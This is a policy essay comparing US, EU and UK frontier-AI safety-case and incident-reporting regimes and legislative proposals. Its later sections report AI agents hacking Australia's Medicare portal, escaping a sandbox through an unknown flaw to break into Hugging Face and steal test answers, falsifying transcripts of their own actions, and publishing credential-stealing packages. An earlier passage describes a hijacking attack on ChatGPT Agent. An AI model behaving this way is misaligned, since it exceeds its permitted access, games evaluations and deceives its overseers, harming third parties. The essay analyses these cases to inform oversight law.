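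The standard in these lawsuits is mostly the company's own framework, so a company can face greater legal risk than a competitor that is less safe and less open. Suppose one company promises to run filters on every conversation but mistakenly leaves them off for some contractors. It may have broken the law. A second company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" and never had filters probably hasn't. The first company's lawyers will presumably recommend a vaguer framework the next year. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify a material change, but doesn't forbid it from making the framework vaguer.

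SB 53 still constrains companies somewhat. They could previously abandon a safety promise without telling anyone, but now they must keep it or change it in public, where customers, journalists and their own staff can object.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out quite different from SB 53. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This set a standard of acceptable risk that a company couldn't have met just by following its own rules. The standard was vague, though, and a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, probably after something had gone wrong.

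The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and dropped the ban on unreasonable risk. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". New York had also initially passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence.

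The two laws now share "largely identical scope", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Like California, New York will require a framework and published summaries of risk assessments. Dunne (2026), a commentator at George Washington University, notes that New York's law also sets up an oversight office. Its staff might read the filings more closely than a busy attorney general would, but the office has no power to approve or reject a model.

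Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, copies much of California's law and also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Levi and colleagues call this a significant step further than the other two states. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

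The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement because an Illinois auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run, or that its filters were off.

But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law's procedural duties. If the framework lets the company release a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the auditor can still confirm that the company followed it. The only audit that an American law will compel doesn't have to address the more important question of whether the evidence supports the conclusion that the risk is low. METR's reviews of Anthropic did address that question, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily.

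Akerman, another law firm, compares SB 315 to American securities law, which lets a company sell a risky investment as long as it discloses the risk. The Illinois law likewise gives the state no explicit power to judge models or their outputs. But an investor who reads the disclosure can decline to invest, while people killed in an attack that a model made possible had no such choice. Disclosure protects them only if it leads someone else to act.

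Disclosure might do that. Insurers, large customers and legislators will read the same reports, and a company that published an estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe would be in serious trouble whether or not it had broken a law. That gives companies a good reason not to publish such an estimate, and none of the three states requires them to state a probability for any risk.

More states may follow. CSIS finds an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish and implement safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. It also notes that the federal government has actively opposed the states' efforts to regulate frontier AI.

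### Federal agreements and the White House Accord

No federal law requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk. The government relies on companies to cooperate, and they often have.

The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a method of hijacking the agent, an attacker could have taken control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

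The agreements reverse the roles in a safety case. The government looks for evidence that a model is dangerous, and the company doesn't have to argue that it is safe. If the testers run out of time, the company can release the model.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this arrangement. It creates a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of cyberattacks, but gives them no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

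The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of what happens inside a company. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and federal legislation could follow, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

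The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

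The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they will presumably audit. That could turn out well if the companies let the auditors help write the standards. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the six companies don't have to reach a common level of safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

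A company that missed every deadline would break no law. It might still hesitate to miss them, because the task force that oversees the accord answers to the president and is chaired by the director of national intelligence. This informal pressure could easily matter more to a large company than a $1 million penalty. But it can disappear suddenly if the administration changes its mind, and nobody outside the government can enforce it.

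### The United Kingdom

Britain has required safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms for decades but has no equivalent law for frontier AI. The government repeated a manifesto promise to place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" in its response to a consultation on AI and cyber security. By December 2026 it had passed no such law, and the business secretary had rejected compulsory testing.

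The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and its researchers have done much of the work on AI safety cases. But developers give it access by agreement, and it can't require them to complete any safety case template it publishes.

### The results of the test

The table includes North Sea platforms for comparison.

| Regime | Must the developer argue that the model is safe enough? | To whom? | Against what standard? | Can the state refuse? |
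|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety cases | Yes, for each installation | HSE | ALARP | Yes, before operation |
| EU AI Act, for companies that sign the Code | Yes, in the model report | AI Office | The company's own criteria, which it must justify | Only after release |
| EU AI Act, for other companies | Unclear; they must show adequate testing and mitigation | Commission | The Act's general duties | Only after release |
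| California (SB 53) | No; it summarises its risk assessments | Mainly the public | The company's own framework | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | No; much the same as California | Mainly the public | The company's own framework | No |
| Illinois (SB 315, main duties from 2028) | No, but an auditor checks compliance | Auditor and public | The company's own framework and the law's procedures | No |
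| US federal agreements and White House Accord (voluntary) | No | Not applicable | Each company's internal standards | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Not applicable | None | No |

### The standards that companies write for themselves

Since these regimes mostly leave the standard to the company, their effect depends heavily on what companies put in their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The best framework scored 35% and the worst 8%.

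Nearly all the companies had the most serious gaps. They generally hadn't set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or described a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The risk limit and the capability thresholds are acceptance criteria. Without them, an outsider can't tell in advance which test result would stop a release, and the company can wait to decide until it has seen the results.

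The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best practice on each criterion from the 12 frameworks. So companies could improve a lot by imitating each other, but almost half of what the researchers were looking for wasn't in any of the frameworks.

These scores depend on the criteria. Some of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes quantitative risk management, and a framework without numbers was bound to score badly. Koessler and colleagues, who think risk estimates are currently too unreliable to determine decisions, might excuse a company for leaving out a numerical limit. Leaving out the capabilities that would make the company pause is harder to excuse, because naming them doesn't require estimating probabilities. A low score also doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous, since a company may do more than it writes down.

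The frameworks in the study predate most of the legal duties, and some companies, including OpenAI, have since rewritten theirs. Lawmakers also borrowed from what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' own documents that are relevant to the measures in the Code's third draft. Basing a law on current practice makes compliance cheaper, but the law will also tend to have the same gaps.

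Some developers have no existing framework to copy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' frameworks with the Code's rule that a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It listed a framework for each of the five Western companies in the comparison and none for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

California's attorney general can do little about a weak framework if the company follows it, and the same will be true of Illinois's auditors. The AI Office can do more, because signatories to the Code must justify their criteria as well as apply them. It could tell a company that its tiers are too high or its safety margin too small, but to do so it would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, which the Code doesn't define.

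## Proposals to make release depend on government review

A law that requires a safety case also has to specify what happens between filing and release. The developer might be free to release the model as soon as it files, or have to wait until an official approves it. American and British proposals cover almost the whole range between these two options, and none of those described here was law in early December 2026.

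### Four strengths of duty

The weakest duty is to file the safety case with an agency, after which the developer can release the model whenever it likes, much as companies that sign the EU's code can now. A law can also make the developer wait for a fixed period after filing, so that officials have time to read the case, test the model and comment. It can go further and let the agency block the release by objecting. The strictest duty is to get the agency's approval before release, as operators of North Sea oil platforms must before they start operating.

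The US Food and Drug Administration imposes both of the stricter duties, often for the same drug. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. But the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

| Duty | Who has to prove something? | What if the agency is late? |
|---|---|---|
| File the case | Nobody before release; the government, if it wants to act later | Nothing changes |
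| File and wait | The developer gives its reasons but doesn't have to convince anyone | The developer may release when the period ends |
| File and proceed unless the government objects | The government must show grounds for objecting | The developer may release |
| Proceed only with approval | The developer must convince the agency | The model stays unreleased |

Moving the burden of proof from the government to developers can keep more dangerous models from being released, but it can also hold back safe ones. Suppose 5 out of 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and whoever has the burden can prove a true claim 60% of the time and never proves a false one. If the government has to prove danger, it stops three of the dangerous models and the other two are released. If developers have to prove safety, no dangerous models are released, but neither are 38 of the 95 safe ones. With these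 invented figures, putting the burden on developers is better only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a strict safety standard but a weak filing requirement. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer would have judged the model's risk itself and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance, but would not have needed a reply to release it. The attorney general would have had to sue to stop a model, so most of the burden would have been on the state.

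Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. California instead passed SB 53, which does not ban unreasonable risk. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 before endorsing SB 53.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a version of filing and waiting in which the most capable models must undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. Developers would also have to explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed, which is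 roughly what a safety case does.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware. OpenAI argues that a slow agency shouldn't hold up companies that improve their models through frequent releases. It also wants the evaluations to become mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise.

Congress could effectively end the duty in OpenAI's rule by underfunding the agency. Suppose CAISI has enough experts to evaluate 12 models a year and companies submit 20. Under OpenAI's rule, eight models a year would be released without a finished evaluation. These could easily include the most dangerous models, which probably take longest to test. Under an approval rule, releases would be delayed instead, and after three years the agency would have a backlog of 24 models, or two years' work. The agency would do better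 under either rule if it could choose which models to examine first.

OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules for AI. Yet under its blueprint a private company could release a model the day after CAISI reported that it was dangerous. OpenAI could answer that elected politicians would have chosen this arrangement, and that it wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities later. Publishing the findings would also put some pressure on the company, and OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that no recognised body has evaluated, but the company could still release the model.

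### Anthropic's framework

 

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) set out several ways a government could block dangerous models. Most would let the developer proceed unless the government objects. Summarizing the framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so fast.

The developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of it. An agency could act if the developer hadn't published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator didn't get enough time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more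 models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists optional limits on the agency. One would require the agency to sue for every remedy instead of imposing remedies itself, perhaps with temporary orders available in emergencies. Another would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so if its scientists found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed, the agency could act only if one of the other three violations had also occurred.

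The argument for these limits is that an official could use the power to block models to punish a company, delaying its model for political reasons while approving a rival's equally dangerous one. Anthropic would therefore require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. The concern is serious, but consistent treatment and quick court appeals address it more directly than stopping the agency's experts from using what they know.

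The framework depends heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature supply of them doesn't yet exist. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests remedies including government ratings, random assignment of evaluators to companies, and a common industry fund to pay the evaluators. Random assignment seems the most useful, because an evaluator that can't choose its clients has little reason to please them.

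### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that also included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI.

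The bill would let a developer release a model without waiting for approval. The developer would have to publish a report on the model by the day of release, and the largest developers would also have to hire a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor would examine the company continuously and report to the department at least every six months. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the assessor would have to judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it.

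A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill sets no numerical limit on risk. If the assessor finds a weakness, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The assessor then has a week to give its opinion of the developer's response. The bill doesn't itself require the developer to make the corrections, but it requires the department to write rules on when they become mandatory.

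The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A temporary order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding based on current facts.

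Delay by the Secretary benefits the developer even here, because the temporary order lapses if the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary hasn't ruled by day 45. The Secretary can't then issue another one on the same facts. But courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who weighed the evidence differently would usually have to let it stand.

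The department would license the assessors and would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. It would need staff able to tell a good assessor from a bad one, so relying on private assessors would spread the work without removing the need for expertise in government. The largest developers wouldn't have to hire an assessor until a year after the department had licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if the department licensed nobody.

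Assessors could also be captured by the developers that choose and pay them. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the industry and lets the department revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. But an assessor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Immunity may persuade cautious organisations to become assessors, but it also removes one of the main reasons for assessors to fear being too lenient. Preventing leniency would therefore depend heavily on the department's willingness to revoke licences.

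Some people suspect that large companies want regulation because it will burden their smaller competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The thresholds in these proposals partly address this concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would need an assessor only if, over three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

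Covering only companies that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold leaves a gap. A company that spent $30 billion on a very powerful model and kept it for its own use might have almost no revenue, and so would not have to hire an assessor. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering companies that exceed either threshold.

The FRONTIER Act deals with internal models better than most of the other proposals for companies above its thresholds. Assessors would have to examine the risks from a company's internal use of its models, and the company would normally report on those risks to the department every three months. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop internal use or even development, including at companies too small to need an assessor. OpenAI proposes mandatory evaluation only before public release, though it also wants certified assessors to examine highly capable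 internal models periodically.

### Licences and bans

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for Britain by the campaign group ControlAI, would impose the strictest duty. It would turn the AI Security Institute into a regulator and require a licence to train any model using more than $10^{25}$ operations. Nobody could develop or deploy a system for which "a robust safety case cannot be made" about the capabilities of concern. The developer would therefore have the burden of proof before training, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

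ControlAI sets no deadline for the regulator's decisions. Since a developer couldn't begin without a licence, a late decision would presumably have the same effect as a refusal, except that the developer would have no reasons to appeal against. A deadline, with an automatic right to a hearing if the regulator missed it, would help without requiring the regulator to approve anything by default.

Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, but would get it automatically if they didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. This would spare small companies most of the paperwork. A further licence would cover data centres that can perform more than $10^{17}$ operations a second. A data centre running at exactly that speed would need about three years to reach the training threshold, so the licence would cover many facilities too small to train a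 frontier model in a reasonable time.

Licensing data centres is one way to deal with developers who ignore the law, but it works only inside the country. A British licence can't stop a foreign company from training a model abroad and publishing its weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also have limited reach. It would apply to modified versions of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who had already downloaded the weights and acted independently of them could keep using the model.

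Opponents argue that strict rules would hold back careful companies while dangerous models arrived from elsewhere. A licence does little good, as they say, for models that foreign companies have already published. But the objection is much weaker for models that only a few companies in one country can build, and reviewing those models before their weights are released may be the last chance to prevent harm.

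ControlAI would also ban some systems regardless of what evidence their developers provided. They include AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. Anthropic says that AI is already automating parts of AI research, so the second ban, read literally, would outlaw work now under way.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. A ban is stricter than any of the four duties, since even an excellent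 safety case can't get a banned system approved. Supporters of the ban think nobody can write such a case for superintelligence. Reason's headline suggests that critics fear the definitions would cover ordinary models already in use.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress, and it published the text on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft as 37 pages long and unfinished, with an empty section for findings and some penalties left blank. The draft doesn't name Anthropic, but the company has confirmed that it is its work.

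Under the draft, outside evaluators would examine the largest developers' models every 180 days. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. To stop the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend it, initially for 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

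This is close to the reverse of a safety case. The government would have to show that the model is dangerous, mostly with evidence the developer had produced, and the model would stay in use if that evidence was inconclusive.

The word "imminent" makes the burden even heavier. Suppose the department proves beyond doubt that a model has a hidden flaw with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. A judge could still reasonably decide that a harm which will probably never happen isn't imminent. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, even if the harm might come much later, so a Secretary could argue that the 3% flaw qualifies.

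Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, the model's users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model in use.

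The evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June. Hashim reports that the draft gives the department no power to set standards for evaluators later. The draft would also override state laws on some of the same subjects and prevent states from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

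In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft puts the June framework into legislative language and leaves out some of what the company wants. He also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz answers that a company's opening draft shows what it would settle for.

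Hashim praises the draft's rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Involving a court is also reasonable, because a president can influence a cabinet secretary more easily than a court, and Hashim says a capricious administration has targeted Anthropic. But a court could protect companies from abuse by reviewing an order soon after the department issued it, so the department doesn't need to win a case first while the model stays in use.

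### A disputed estimate

Suppose a developer estimates that its new model has a 0.5% chance of causing an incident that kills more than 50 people within a year, and an independent assessor estimates 3% from the same evidence. Suppose also that the legislature has added a 1% limit to each proposal, since none of them sets one.

| Design | Who decides? | May people use the model meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
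| Filing only | The developer | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Only inside the company, until CAISI finishes or runs out of time |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Yes, unless there is a temporary order |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer at first; the Secretary of Commerce if the risk is imminent | Yes, until the Secretary issues an order |
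| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Yes, until the judge issues an order |
| ControlAI's licence | The regulator | No |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could publish the assessor's estimate of 3%, explain why it prefers its own estimate of 0.5%, and release the model. The limit would then apply only to the developer's estimate, which gives the developer a reason to estimate low.

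Under Anthropic's framework, the assessor's 3% estimate could itself be a reason for the agency to act, because it is an evaluator's finding of significant risk. If the assessor had agreed with the developer and only the agency's own scientists had estimated 3%, the optional limit on the agency's discretion would require it to let the model stay in use.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor has to report only every six months, so it might not have reached its estimate until months after the release. Without the added 1% limit, the two estimates might lead to the same result under the bill's own test. A 3% chance of killing 60 people means 1.8 expected deaths, or about $25 million at the US Department of Transportation's value of a life. A popular model could easily be worth more than that, so the assessor might call even a 3% risk acceptable.

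The disagreement would matter for a larger catastrophe. If the incident would kill a million people, the expected loss is about $69 billion at the developer's estimate of 0.5% and $411 billion at the assessor's estimate of 3%. A model with benefits worth $200 billion would pass on the first estimate and fail on the second. Someone would also have to estimate the benefits, and the developer's estimate of those will be optimistic too.

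Under Anthropic's draft, a judge with no background in AI would have to choose between the two estimates or arrive at a third. The judge couldn't defer to the assessor just because the assessor is independent. If both estimates seemed plausible, the department would probably lose, because it has the burden of proof.

A licensing regulator could refuse the licence because the developer hadn't explained a sixfold disagreement between the estimates, and ask for better evidence. It wouldn't have to decide which estimate was right. Britain's offshore inspectors use their issue notes this way. But one pessimistic assessor could keep a safe and useful model off the market for months.

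A compromise would be to suspend the release automatically when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit, but only for a fixed time, such as the 45 days that both American bills use for temporary orders. The agency would have to decide within that time and publish its reasons. The legislature would still have to choose whether the model is released or held back if the agency misses the deadline. It could reasonably allow the release if the possible incident would kill 60 people, but if it would kill a million, it would make more sense to hold the model back until the agency decides.

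## What developers would have to disclose to government

An agency that reviews a safety case starts out knowing much less than the company that wrote it. A law can narrow this gap by requiring developers to file documents, report incidents, answer questions, and give officials access to models, records and staff.

A safety case might claim that the company tests its most dangerous models on computers that can't reach the internet. An official who reads the filed document can tell whether the claim is clear, how much of the argument depends on it and whether it matches the company's safety framework. An incident report that one of these models reached the internet during testing would prove the claim false. The official can ask questions to learn what the document left out, such as whether the test machines have a connection for installing software. An agency with access can inspect the network,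 talk to the engineers who run it and hire someone to try to reach the internet from the test machines.

American state laws rely mostly on filing and incident reports. The European Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself.

### Recipients and deadlines

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The table's European and Californian deadlines come from Kodama and Chen (2026), *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for companies' staff. New York's come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

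| Rule | What the developer reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule it chooses |
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
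| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU code | Model report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, with some extensions |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | AI Office | 10 days |
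| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |

Illinois also requires incident reports, and all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

European incident reports must contain much more than Californian ones. A company that signs the code must explain the root cause, the chain of events and what it has done to fix the problem. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A Californian report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. New York will require the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A company could comply with either state's rules in a few sentences that give an official no way to tell whether the safety case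 still holds.

California's quarterly summaries have a different weakness, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in its recommended amendments to SB 53. A company has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to do, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports that cover every category of catastrophic risk.

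### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

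OpenAI's security team searched billions of past test and training runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. When the prime minister told the public later that month, he said the agent wasn't believed to have accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

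The government received its first warning 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, and then waited at least 29 more. Deadlines that start at discovery can shorten only the second delay. Counting from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August.

But OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach under either law. New York's wasn't in force, and the breach doesn't appear to have caused the kind of harm that California's requires. California's law also lists the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of such a report, but no foreign government. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time, though its government hopes to introduce one in 2027. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office.

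A better rule would require developers to tell the victim directly, through a contact monitored around the clock. The report to the regulator should also include when the incident began, when the company noticed and when it warned the victim. These times would let the regulator check the company's safety case, since a company that takes eight weeks to notice a break-in can't credibly claim that its monitoring would stop an attack within hours.

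### The escape to Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

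Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack until well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the three state laws arguably wouldn't require the developer to report this incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident apply only if someone has already suffered serious harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

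In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Herbosch (2026) has since reported in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. But OpenAI could still say that a hack that caused little financial damage and no injuries didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

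This definition excludes some of the most useful incidents for checking a safety case. Nobody died because of the escape, but it proved that a sandbox didn't work, and a regulator would want to know that before accepting another company's claim about a similar one. LawAI recommends requiring reports of events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not they cause harm. Companies would also have to have reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking. OpenAI has asked California to toughen the law, including by covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

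OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, though Herbosch shows that it was unclear whether the company had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but neither document is binding.

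It also mattered that the Act may not cover internal models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, during the incident, which gave the AI Office stronger grounds to require a report. If the unreleased model had been the only one to escape, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials.

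### When the state has to ask

In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the start of October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California sued on 16 November.

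According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general, published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

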